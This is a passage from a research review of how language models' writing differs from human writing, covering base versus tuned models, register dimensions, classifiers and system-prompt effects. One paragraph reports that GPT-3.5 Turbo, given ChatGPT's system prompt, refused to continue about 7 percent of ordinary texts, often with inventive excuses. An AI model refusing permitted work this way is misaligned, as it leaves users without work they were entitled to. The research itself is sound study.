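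Compared with people, all four Llama models also join clauses with *and* more often and use downtoners (*barely*, *nearly*) less often, while both GPT-4o models do the reverse. Llama's base models already showed these patterns, so the patterns predate its Assistant persona and remained after instruction tuning.

The vocabulary shows the same mixture. *Camaraderie* and *palpable* are among the most overused words of all four tuned models. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* 162 times as often as people, and Llama 3 70B Instruct 24 times. *Tapestry* is on the lists of overused words for GPT-4o but not for Llama. GPT-4o used it 155 times as often as people, and in 23 percent of its continuations. The models use such words, which are unremarkable in a novel, in many genres where human writers would avoid them. The words persist across situations, so by that test they belong to an idiolect. The tuned models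 also used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people, which may reflect a disposition to avoid offensive content more than a taste in words.

Reinhart and colleagues also tested how well this style carries over to another model. They trained classifiers to distinguish human texts from those of one model, then applied them to scientific abstracts written by people or by the older GPT-3.5. Classifiers trained on Llama 3 Instruct were right 58 to 68 percent of the time, while those trained on the base models were right 51 to 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Tuned models from two companies thus have something in common that Llama's base models lack, but not enough for reliable detection.

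### How recognizable the models are

A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified passages from the first corpus by source, with seven possible sources (the human authors and the six models). Its accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing. In most errors, it confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2 percent of the model texts as human and 9.8 percent of the human texts as model-written.

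The researchers also trained classifiers to separate human text from that of a single model. They again used random forests, along with lasso regression, which adds up weighted feature rates and drops features that contribute little. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after training on the first corpus and testing on the second.

| Model | Random forest | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 95.3% |
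| GPT-4o Mini | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93.5% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 70B base | 94.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may make a model's writing easier to tell from a person's. The lasso results support this, but the random forest recognized the 70B base model slightly better than its Instruct version. In the reverse test, which used the second corpus for training, the base model was 2.7 points harder to recognize than the Instruct version. The base models don't write just like people, even though their average rates are close to human ones.

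The researchers infer that combinations of features distinguish the base models' texts from human writing, since a lasso regression considers each feature separately. Decision trees can also use a feature that is much too common in some texts and much too rare in others, which the lasso's weighted sum can't. Llama's base models produce erratic texts, including one that repeats the name *Deborah* 308 times. Tuning seems to have made the models differ from human writing in consistent ways instead of erratic ones, and a reader would notice that consistency as a character.

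### Different prompts for base and tuned models

In this study, Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct differed in their prompts as well as their post-training. The base models received only a passage to continue, whereas the tuned models also received an instruction to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The instruction affected the tuned models' vocabulary. Llama 3 8B Instruct used the word *continuation* 52 times as often as people did, because it began some replies by announcing the continuation of the text.

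The instruction could also affect grammar. A request for 500 words may call for a complete piece that ends with a summary, while the human and base-model passages can stop mid-argument. Chat models also normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Some of the dense style could therefore be a register for answering requests, and the same model might write differently if given only the passage.

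Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the missing control, although they measured diversity instead of grammar. They used five pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and 53 story ideas from a writing forum on Reddit. The base models continued a human story from a prompt containing the idea and the story's first 20 tokens. The tuned models wrote stories from the same completion prompt and, separately, from a chat prompt that instructed them to write a story. Each model wrote 50 stories per idea and prompt type. One measure was the Vendi score, the effective number of different stories in a set, which runs from 1 if the stories are all alike to 50 if they have nothing in common.

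Given identical prompts, the tuned models wrote less diverse stories than the base models in all five pairs (p < .001). The chat prompt reduced diversity further in nearly every comparison. If grammar behaves like diversity, Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct would still differ in grammar without the instruction, but by less.

The template can have a large effect by itself. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes asking fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most answers given with the template made time a river or a weaver, while those given without it also made time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. *LLM DNA* (2025) presents a method for identifying related models from their outputs. The method was 1 to 3 percent more accurate without templates, and the paper describes omitting them as the fairer way to compare tuned models with base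 ones. Omitting the template has a drawback for a study of personas, however, because users meet the Assistant inside it, and a tuned model that only continues bare text may not be playing that character.

### A null result from four pairs

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training isn't the source of the "AI voice" at all. He had 13 models write 1,000 replies each to 15 essay instructions, on topics such as remote work and climate change. He counted 24 surface features, including punctuation marks, headers, bullet points and phrases such as *delve into*. For each feature f he computed an amplification ratio,

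AR(f) = P_M(f) / P_C(f)

where P_M is the feature's frequency in the model's replies and P_C its frequency in a sample of training text. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the corpus does. He then averaged the 24 ratios and compared four base models with their tuned versions.

| Pair | Base model, mean ratio | Tuned model, mean ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
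| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Since every p-value is above 0.25, Mahapatra concludes that post-training neither creates nor worsens the divergence from human text. But the average in the first row rose nearly thirteenfold, so the nonsignificant result there needs a closer look.

Most of the OLMo figure comes from markdown headers, whose ratio of 2,096.75 in the tuned model is 84 percent of the total for all 24 features. Most of the rest comes from *in conclusion*, at 247.91. The other 22 features average about 7.5, close to the base model's overall mean. Headers and closing phrases are genre features, so this pair shows a large change of genre and little sign of any other change.

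The header ratio is so high because its denominator is almost zero. Headers make up 0.000042 percent of Dolma, the corpus for the OLMo models, or about 13 headers in a sample of 30 million tokens. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus for the other models. The same replies would have a header ratio of about 2.6 if measured against the Pile. The tuned OLMo model wrote about one header per 1,100 tokens, or roughly one for each full-length reply.

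The same outlier explains the p-value. Mahapatra doesn't name his test, but the figures are about what a t-test across the 24 features would give. A t statistic is a mean divided by its standard error. Suppose that one of n features rises by X and the others don't change. The mean rise is X/n, and the standard error is

√(X²/n) / √n = X/n

so t = 1, however large X is. With 24 features that gives p = 0.33. If the tuned model had written ten times as many headers, the result would have been no more significant.

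One phrase, *delve into*, also explains why the mean ratio fell in the Llama 3.1 pair, the only pair where it did. The phrase has a ratio of 177.59 in the base model, against a baseline of about 18 occurrences in 30 million tokens. Without it, the mean rises from 5.2 in the base model to at least 7.3 in the tuned model. The Mistral comparison is flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

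A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a very large one. For OLMo, a t-test with p = 0.26 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −75 to +270 for the change in the mean ratio. To show that tuning makes no difference, a researcher would have to decide beforehand how small a change is negligible, then find an interval entirely within that limit. Treating the four pairs as the observations wouldn't help. Even if tuning had no effect, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight, so they can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold on direction alone. Comparing the 1,000 replies per model feature by feature could have provided a much stronger test, as the paired passages did for Reinhart and colleagues.

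The null result also has little bearing on grammar, because the 24 features don't include participial clauses, nominalizations or passives. Mahapatra has better evidence from the base models, whose mean ratios of 2.9 to 12.4 show that some overuse precedes post-training. He attributes this overuse partly to context, since the instructions call for formal exposition while the corpora contain every kind of text. An essay should have more headers and more uses of *in conclusion* than the average web page. Much of what he measures may therefore be the register of essays, which base models can write too.

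### Six pairs continuing scientific abstracts

Two studies from Florida State University compared more pairs of base and tuned models, using more text and a design closer to that of Reinhart and colleagues. Models from six families continued 42,000 biomedical abstracts written before ChatGPT. The tuned models received only a short message telling them to reply with the continuation and nothing else, so the prompts differed less and did not specify a style.

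Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, recorded how often each word occurred at least once in a stretch of 50 tokens. With H, B and I as the shares for human, base and instruction-tuned text, a word's score is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

A word scores high only if the tuned model uses it more than both people and the base model do, and any overuse by the base model lowers the score. If a word appears in 10 percent of stretches of human text, 12 percent of the base model's and 20 percent of the tuned model's, its score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The top 20 words across the six families include *furthermore*, *additionally*, *highlight* and *crucial*.

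In every model family, the shift was larger in the tuned model than in the base model, by a factor of 1.19 for Llama 3.1 and 1.73 for Falcon 3. The direction of this difference is partly a result of the method, because the score selects words that the tuned model uses more. The list of words is better evidence, since it hardly changed when the researchers sampled different stretches of text, and 22 of the top 30 content words had appeared in earlier research on AI vocabulary. Ming and colleagues note that their measure can't separate the stages of post-training or establish a cause.

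Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, used the same abstracts to measure how far each model's word use was from the human authors'. The base models already overused *suggest* as much as the tuned models did. In five of the six families, the tuned model was closer to human usage overall than the base model, but in four of the six it was further away when only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted. Tuning can therefore bring common function words closer to human usage while moving the more noticeable content words further from it.

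On another 8,400 abstracts, Llama 3.1 was the only family whose tuned model was further from human usage overall than its base model, scoring 0.0338 against 0.0331. Falcon 3 moved closer with tuning, from 0.0346 to 0.0306. Llama was also the only family in which Reinhart and colleagues could compare a base model with a tuned one, so their finding that tuning moves a model's writing further from people's may be partly specific to Llama.

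## Sixteen models measured on six dimensions of English register

Reinhart and colleagues counted features one at a time, whereas three linguists at Charles University in Prague scored every text on Biber's six dimensions. They used much the same continuation design on sixteen models from five developers and published the results in September 2025 as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. A companion paper by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, documents the texts the models wrote.

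### Continuing 500 British texts

The human texts come from BE21, a corpus of 500 samples of recent British English in genres from press reports to romance fiction. Each sample has about 2,000 words, and all predate ChatGPT. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of a sample and compared its continuation with the rest of the human text. They scored both with Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger.

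Base models received only the passage. Tuned models also received a short system prompt with instructions to continue the passage "in the same manner and style" for at least 5,000 words and not to worry about facts. Without this prompt, they tended to summarize the passage or answer questions in it. The base and tuned conditions therefore differ in their prompts as well as in training, as they did for Llama 3.

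No model wrote 5,000 words on average. The mean length ran from about 630 words for GPT-4 to about 2,700 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The sixteen models include two versions each of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. *Benchmark* lists its Claude models as 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Opus and 4 Sonnet, but the identifiers in the companion paper belong to Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers generated most of the English texts between June 2024 and February 2025. The texts from GPT-4.5, the newest model, followed in May 2025. The researchers planned to add GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

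The Czech National Corpus' interactive version, *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, lets readers open any score and see the texts behind it. The publisher John Benjamins lists a journal version of the study on its author page, *Anna Marklová*.

### Measuring the distance from the author

For each text and dimension, the researchers subtract the model's score from the author's. They also subtract the score of the author's first part from that of the second:

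Δv = v(author's second part) − v(model)

i = v(author's second part) − v(author's first part)

The second difference shows how much a text changes by itself as it goes on. For dimension d, the benchmark score is the average of the first difference divided by the standard error of the second:

b_d = mean(Δv_d) / SE(i_d)

The standard error is the amount by which an average would typically vary from one sample of texts to another. The researchers estimate it by drawing new samples from their own texts many times over. The overall distance B is the length of the vector of scores, which for English is

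B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

The following figures are invented, and cover three dimensions and an assumed 500 texts. On Dimension 3, positive scores indicate explicit reference, as in Biber.

| Dimension | Author's mean | Model's mean | Mean Δv | Standard error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved (+) vs. informational (−) | −5.0 | −9.0 | 4.0 | 0.358 | 11.2 |
| 2. Narrative (+) vs. non-narrative (−) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.134 | 1.5 |
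| 3. Explicit (+) vs. situation-dependent (−) | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.134 | −14.9 |

Here B = √(11.2² + 1.5² + 14.9²), or about 18.7. Each b is the author's score minus the model's, so a positive b means that the model scored lower than the author. The 11.2 on Dimension 1 is therefore a move towards informational writing. In the human baseline, a move towards informational writing gives a negative number instead.

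That baseline isn't zero on Dimension 1, where the authors' second parts scored 1.5 points lower on average than their first parts, perhaps because samples often open with a scene or a direct address. A model that kept exactly to the style of its 500-word prompt would therefore have scored as slightly more involved than the author. Most models scored as less involved, so they moved in the same direction as the authors but further.

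The size of b is easy to misread because it depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the shift. With 500 texts, a standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 22.4 (√500). The 11.2 in the example is therefore a shift of half a standard deviation, and the strongest colours on the researchers' chart, which stand for 50 standard errors, correspond to about 2.2 standard deviations. With 2,000 texts, every b would have doubled even if the models' writing stayed the same.

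A low B also doesn't guarantee that a model writes like people. If every text a model wrote, from a mystery novel to a tax guide, had the average human score on each dimension, the model's B would be zero. The researchers recognize that such sameness would be a failure, and they plot the texts individually to look for it.

### Denser and more explicit, but less abstract

Most models moved towards informational production on Dimension 1, explicit reference on Dimension 3 and non-abstract information on Dimension 5. They reproduced narrative (Dimension 2) and on-line elaboration (Dimension 6) well, with small average shifts. They were least accurate on Dimension 3, where the shifts went in the same direction across models and many were very large.

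*Benchmark* reverses Biber's poles on Dimension 3, but other evidence supports the direction the researchers report. The tuned models that Reinhart and colleagues tested also overused features of explicit reference. In his online reading notes, *llm style*, Reinhart summarizes a factor analysis by Goulart and colleagues, who found GPT-3.5's assignments more explicit, denser and less involved than students' work. He considers the Prague results similar to his own, though he notes that the shift on Dimension 1 varies a lot by model.

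Academic and official prose is abstract as well as explicit, but the models became less abstract. This fits the many nominalizations and few passives that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o's writing and Dentella and colleagues found in ChatGPT's. The average shift therefore matches a known register only in part.

Emotional writing can score as more informational if it is full of adjectives before nouns, because these count towards the informational pole. In one of the researchers' examples, a memoir's author reflects on having said "Hope so!" for years without believing it. Llama 3.1 continued in the same plain, reflective way. GPT-4.5 wrote that real hope "is brave, grounding, life-giving" and introduced a husband named Derek with "a persistent cough, a slight fever". Few readers would call GPT-4.5's passage drier than the original.

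The six dimensions don't capture some of the models' habits. The phrase *a testament to the* occurs 163 times per million words in the generated English texts but never in BE21, where the same rate would produce well over a hundred examples. Milička and colleagues found it in tuned models from several companies, while base models used it rarely or not at all. They suggest that the phrase spreads when developers tune models on text written by other models. A habit that spreads this way isn't an idiolect in the usual sense, because many models share it, or a feature of register, because no communicative situation calls for it.

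### Base models and their tuned versions

The best and worst results don't correspond to the models' age or size. The table lists the ones the researchers single out, with the dates they generated the English texts.

| Model | Texts generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, base | December 2024 | Closest to the authors overall |
| davinci-002, base | June 2024 | Very close on Dimension 3; significant shifts on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4 |
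| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | December 2024 and January 2025 | Close on many texts, far off on some |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, completion mode | June and July 2024 | Very close at one temperature setting, second to last at another |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's own system prompt | July 2024 | At the bottom of the ranking |

The training data for OpenAI's davinci-002 end in June 2021, before text by language models was common on the web, and OpenAI never tuned the model to follow instructions. The researchers compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. Its texts all shifted somewhat, with no outliers and no strong differences between genres. It did well on Dimension 3, where nearly all the other models failed, which suggests that the explicit style came from tuning or from training on other models' output. The study can't use davinci-002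 to separate these two causes because the corpus has no tuned version of it.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was, on average, about as far from the authors as the two parts of their own texts were from each other. The Instruct version also matched many texts well but failed completely on others, where its scores clustered around −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4. A score of −30 is far below that of a typical official document. These outputs look more like a breakdown than a choice of register, and a few of them can noticeably shift an average. On the invented scale above, 25 texts out of 500 that each scored 25 points too low would by themselves produce a b of 3.5.

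The researchers compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that simply continues text. On the first two dimensions, the two versions' scores differed mainly in fiction (humour, mystery, romance and general fiction) and were roughly the same in press reports, academic prose and miscellaneous texts. An average over all genres would have hidden this pattern, as Biber warned can happen when registers are mixed.

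This comparison is between two tuned models, one of them a chat model with a system prompt, so it does not isolate the effect of tuning on fiction. *Benchmark* calls the completion version a base model in places, but it is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Milička and colleagues explicitly say is not a base model.

The genre pattern still counts against an idiolect, because an idiolect would have affected news as much as fiction. If the chat version instead had one default register close to informational prose, fiction would shift the most and news hardly at all. But the researchers describe fiction, which usually lies towards the opposite pole from informational prose, as becoming "even more skewed". That wording suggests that the chat version exaggerates what fiction already does, much as GPT-4.5 overdid the memoir, rather than following a default register or an ordinary habit.

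A much larger study of older models also found that base models write more like people. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, counted Biber's features in 467,985 texts by people and eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they grouped the sources by similarity within each of eight genres, human writing was often grouped with the base models. The chat models again wrote the densest, most noun-heavy prose. The prompts gave a title and no sample text, so the dense style doesn't depend on asking a model to continue someone else's writing.

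### The effect of temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. The researchers ran nearly all the models at both settings and found no systematic effect on the six dimensions. When they grouped the results by similarity, the two runs of the same model were usually placed next to each other.

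Although there is no general trend, temperature can matter for a particular model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grouped together at temperature 1, but their runs at temperature 0 fell into different main groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode went from very good at temperature 1 to second to last at temperature 0. Some models also repeat one sentence or paragraph indefinitely at temperature 0, which will distort any count of features.

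Vocabulary does vary with temperature. Milička and colleagues measured the proportion of different words in a moving window of 100 words. This proportion was at least as high at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 in every case except DeepSeek-V3 in Czech. Several of Anthropic's models were close to the human level of variety at both temperatures.

Rallapalli and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next token, with and without a penalty for repetition. The model generally mattered more than the method, but GPT-2, MPT and Mistral were again exceptions. It makes sense that grammar is less sensitive to the method than vocabulary is, because swapping one likely adjective for another changes the variety of words in a text but not its number of adjectives.

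### Eight dimensions of Czech

The researchers repeated the experiment in Czech, which makes up a far smaller part of the models' training data. They used 676 written texts from Koditex, a Czech corpus built on similar principles to BE21, and an existing Czech model with 137 features and eight dimensions. They found no significant shift on any dimension between the two parts of the human texts.

| Dimension | Positive pole | Negative pole | Direction of most models |
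|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dynamic | Static | None |
| 2 | Spontaneous | Prepared | None |
| 3 | More cohesion | Less cohesion | More cohesion |
| 4 | Many themes | One theme | One theme |
| 5 | More marking of the addressee | Less marking of the addressee | Less |
| 6 | General | Particular | General |
| 7 | Prospective | Retrospective | Prospective |
| 8 | Attitudinal | Factual | Factual |

In Czech, the models also addressed the reader less and stuck more to facts, which resembles the move towards informational writing in English, although the Czech and English dimensions don't correspond one to one. The models stayed close to the human authors on the first two dimensions.

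Overall, the models did much worse than in English. Even the best result, a B of nearly 40 by Claude 3 Opus in July 2024, was a distance that hardly any model exceeded in English. In December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0 and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 1 missed the authors' style on all eight dimensions, whereas no model missed it on all six in English.

Part of this gap comes from the formula. A larger sample makes the standard error smaller, and a vector with eight entries tends to be longer than one with six. If a model shifted by the same number of standard deviations on every dimension in both languages, its B would be about a third higher in Czech. Correcting for this would lower Claude 3 Opus's B from 40 to about 30, which is still far from the English result of Llama's base model.

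Some of the remaining distance comes from faulty output. The most common four-word sequence in the human texts occurs about 15 times per million words. Gemini 2.0 Flash used *a to je to* ("and that is the") 1,921 times per million, mostly because it fell into loops. Gemini 1.5 Pro got stuck repeating the word *proti* ("against"). The instructions were in English because some models did not respond properly to Czech ones. Several models sometimes answered in English or in a mixture of the two languages.

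The Czech experiment shows how far tuned models are from human authors but not what tuning contributed, because it lacked a working base model. Both versions of Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable Czech. At temperature 0, davinci-002 got stuck repeating itself, and at temperature 1 it often wrote text that Milička and colleagues compare to nonsense poetry.

### A system prompt as large as a new version

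In most of the experiment, the researchers gave the tuned models the short instruction to continue the text. For one set of texts, they instead gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaked copy of OpenAI's long system prompt for ChatGPT, which begins "You are ChatGPT". That prompt doesn't ask for a continuation, so they added a brief request for one after each passage. The request mostly failed when placed before the passage. The model's weights and temperature were the same in both conditions.

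In English, the scores shifted a great deal, and by similar amounts in all kinds of text. When the researchers grouped the models by similarity, they placed GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long prompt alongside GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, separate from the short-prompt version. In Czech, it was again grouped with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but the short-prompt version was in the same larger group. The long prompt moved the model far from the authors' style in English, to the bottom of the ranking, while in Czech the model ranked in the best quarter.

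The prompt also affected how often the model refused. With the ChatGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to continue 7.0 percent of the English texts, often with an inventive excuse, but it refused none with the short prompt at the same temperature. In Czech, it refused 7.1 percent with the ChatGPT prompt and 0.9 percent with the short one. Milička and colleagues removed refusals from their cleaned texts, so the shift in register and the change in disposition occurred together but were measured separately.

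Some of the shift between the short and long prompts may come from the long prompt's weaker request to imitate. The short prompt explicitly asks for the author's manner and style, while the long one sets up an assistant and adds the request only briefly. How similar two models look also depends on which other models are compared. Rallapalli and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 grouped together in their data too, but most of the other models there, such as GPT-2 and Cohere's, were much less similar. Six averages are also a coarse measure, since two models can match on all six and still use particular words at different rates.

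Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who compares versions of a chat product, because a new release may come with new weights, a new system prompt or both. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, these prompts set an assistant's identity and its norms for refusals, formatting and style. Developers can also change them between releases. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces edits that xAI made within one week to the prompt for its Ask Grok function, including a new line that gave the assistant "a fantastic sense of dry humor". Users who noticed more jokes that week could easily have attributed them to a new model.

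Separating the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt takes four measurements, with the old and new weights each tested under the old and new prompts. Suppose an assistant's score on Dimension 1 falls from 2 to −5 at a new release. If the old weights score −4 under the new prompt, the prompt accounts for six of the seven points and the weights for one. Testing the new weights under the old prompt checks this split, because a prompt may affect the two models differently. Outsiders can seldom make all four measurements on commercial products, because the old weights and current prompts are often unavailable. Comparisons through a developer's API, where researchers write the system prompt themselves, come closer to isolating the effect of the weights, but they don't show what users of the product see.

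Given a page of instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in something like the register of its successors. At least part of what post-training changes between versions may therefore be the register a model uses by default, not the registers it has learned. The shift was similar across genres, from news to fiction, but this does not show that the model has an idiolect. The long prompt gave all the texts the same situation, an assistant answering a user, so a model that adapts its register to the situation would also shift them all.

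Rallapalli and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the main features of model writing are robust to prompting. They infer this because their results agree with those of Reinhart and colleagues, who used different prompts and mostly different models. They did not test the same model with two system prompts. Their conclusion is about the direction in which models differ from people, which could stay the same even if a prompt changed the size of the difference. Similarly, Rudnicka and Juzek argue that users can't remove a default model's linguistic fingerprint by prompting. But a prompt could move a model along Biber's dimensions without removing its habitual phrases.

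A prompt's effect may also wear off. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used prompts to give models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI a sarcastic or a cold persona and followed them over long conversations. The sarcastic personas became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, and each model drifted back towards its own default. The Prague texts are single continuations, so they show a prompt's effect only at the start, when it is probably strongest.

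## Whether models change register with the situation

Researchers can tell register from idiolect by testing whether a model's linguistic features change with the situation, as they do in human writing. Features that stay fixed are more likely to be the model's own habits.

Studies in which models continue a human text are an easy version of this test, because the opening passage already contains the features of its register. The test is harder when the prompt only describes the situation and the model has to choose suitable language itself.

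A model can miss the human rate of a feature in two ways. If h is the human rate in a register and m is the model's rate, their relation across registers is roughly

m = a + bh

The slope b measures adaptation. It is 1 if the model changes as much between registers as people do, and 0 if it doesn't change at all. The constant a is the part of the rate that stays the same across registers.

Suppose people use 10 nominalizations per 1,000 words in conversation and 40 in academic writing. A model that uses 20 and 50 has a slope of 1, so it adapts fully but uses ten too many in both registers. A model that uses 28 and 34 has a slope of 0.2 and hardly adapts. Both use too many nominalizations in conversation, so we can't distinguish the two problems by comparing the models with people in that register alone.

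### Five situations described in prompts

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models* (May 2026), Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues ran the harder test on seven tuned open models: Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For each human text, they wrote a prompt that described the text without using any of its wording. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages, dialects and jobs, how they knew each other, where they were and what they talked about.

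The researchers cut all texts to about 400 words and counted Biber's 67 features with pybiber. They also trained a logistic regression classifier on these features to distinguish human from model texts, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Register | Human texts | Information in the prompt | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recordings of British speakers | Speakers, setting and topics | 98.8% |
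| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary | 95.4% |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | 95.1% |
| Stories | Posts on a writing forum | Another user's story idea | 92.3% |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | 92.0% |

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The researchers' main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of texts. It starts from a similarity score for any two texts,

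k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and y are lists of the 67 standardized feature rates, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The score is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they diverge. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls, and the researchers set it from the median distance between human texts in the register. For m human texts x and n model texts y,

MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

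MMD² is the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the model's texts, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If these averages are .60, .70 and .55, MMD² is .60 + .70 − 1.10 = .20. If the model wrote just as people do, a human text would be as similar to a model text as to another human text, and MMD² would be close to zero.

MMD also detects when a model's texts vary less than human texts, which the Prague benchmark score misses. If half the human letters in a set are chatty and half are formal, a model that always wrote something in between could match the human averages. Its MMD would still be well above zero, because its letters would resemble each other more than they resembled either kind of human letter.

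Even two samples of human text are some distance apart, so Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew pairs of non-overlapping samples from each human corpus and measured the distance between them. The upper end of the resulting range, about 0.0025, is the most they would expect between two sets of human texts.

This standard is strict because both samples come from the same website or the same collection of recordings. Phone calls between Texans, for example, might also fail to match the British conversations. A model outside the range therefore differs from one human corpus, which doesn't show that it fails to write like a human.

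### Furthest from people in conversation

Every model was outside the human range in every register. The gaps are so large that the human range is too narrow to see on the researchers' charts, which plot the distances without listing the figures. Distances from different registers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers set σ and standardized the features separately for each register. But relative to the human range, the models were generally much further from people in conversation than in wikiHow articles. These two registers also had the highest and lowest classifier accuracy.

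The task may explain part of the gap in conversation. The people in the recordings were talking, while the prompt asked the models to write a conversation. People don't reproduce real talk when they invent dialogue either. Berber Sardinha cites earlier research on language textbooks, where speakers take tidy turns and never hesitate or correct themselves. A fairer baseline would be dialogues that people wrote from the same descriptions.

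The researchers also began each model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:" before letting it continue. That phrase is in an assistant's register, and it may have made the stories and conversations sound more like an assistant's writing.

Adding human examples from the same register to the prompt generally made little difference. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news became much closer to human writing with examples, so it could evidently write in a more suitable register than its default. In conversation, however, more than one example made its writing worse. The other models' main problem is probably not a lack of information about the register, since the examples helped them so little.

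To check their prompts, the researchers wrote four alternative versions of the conversation prompt, with different phrasing, tone and order of instructions. The distances changed, more for smaller models, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The correlation between any two versions' distances was at least 0.985. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the other four registers.

Size did not determine the ranking. Apertus 70B and both Qwen models were consistently among the closest to people, and the smaller Qwen has only 8 billion parameters. The ranking also changed from one register to another. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other despite different sizes, and the Gemma models differed greatly from the rest.

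Nieth and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning contributes to the distance between models and people. Apertus, which was tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people in every register except conversation than Llama 3.3 70B was, which was tuned on more than 10 million. But the two models also differ in their pretraining objective, optimizer and method of preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. The study included no base models, because they tend not to follow instructions.

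MMD compares a model with people within one register, so it doesn't measure adaptation and can't distinguish a low slope from a constant habit. Distinguishing them requires comparing the model's own texts across registers.

### Essays that read like encyclopedia entries

Dentella and colleagues made this comparison for ChatGPT-3.5, using college essays and Wikipedia entries. Besides their factor analysis, they ran a principal component analysis on the 27 most frequent function words, such as *the*, *not* and *that*, for two sets of prompts. One set asked for "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article" on a topic. The other told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay, or asked for a 1,000-word "encyclopedia page".

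Their test statistics show how well the first component separates the two registers. A randomly chosen human essay scores higher than a randomly chosen human Wikipedia entry about 98 percent of the time. For ChatGPT, the figure was 52 percent with the prompts that specified 1,000 words, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and 93 percent with the other prompts.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT varies its register less than people do, even with the better prompts. The 93 percent figure is compatible with this because it reflects how consistently the two sets differ, not how far apart they are. On the second component, ChatGPT barely separated the registers with either set of prompts.

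Still, the effect is surprisingly large for what Dentella and colleagues describe as only a change in wording. The requests for 1,000 words left out *argumentative* and *Wikipedia*, so they were also less specific about the kind of text required. ChatGPT distinguished the registers much better when the prompt specified them precisely.

The factor analysis used only the texts from the less specific prompts. On its first factor, information density, human essays were much less dense than human Wikipedia entries, while ChatGPT's essays and entries both resembled the human entries. This looks like a default register that the model used when the prompt didn't clearly call for another. The same analysis of the texts from the more specific prompts might have found more adaptation.

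### Textbooks, letters and song lyrics

Researchers at Northern Arizona University found a similar default within academic writing. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compares 100 texts by ChatGPT with 100 by people, covering journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT reproduced the register of journal articles moderately well, but its biology textbook writing often had the dense, technical style of a journal article instead of the simpler language people use to teach beginners.

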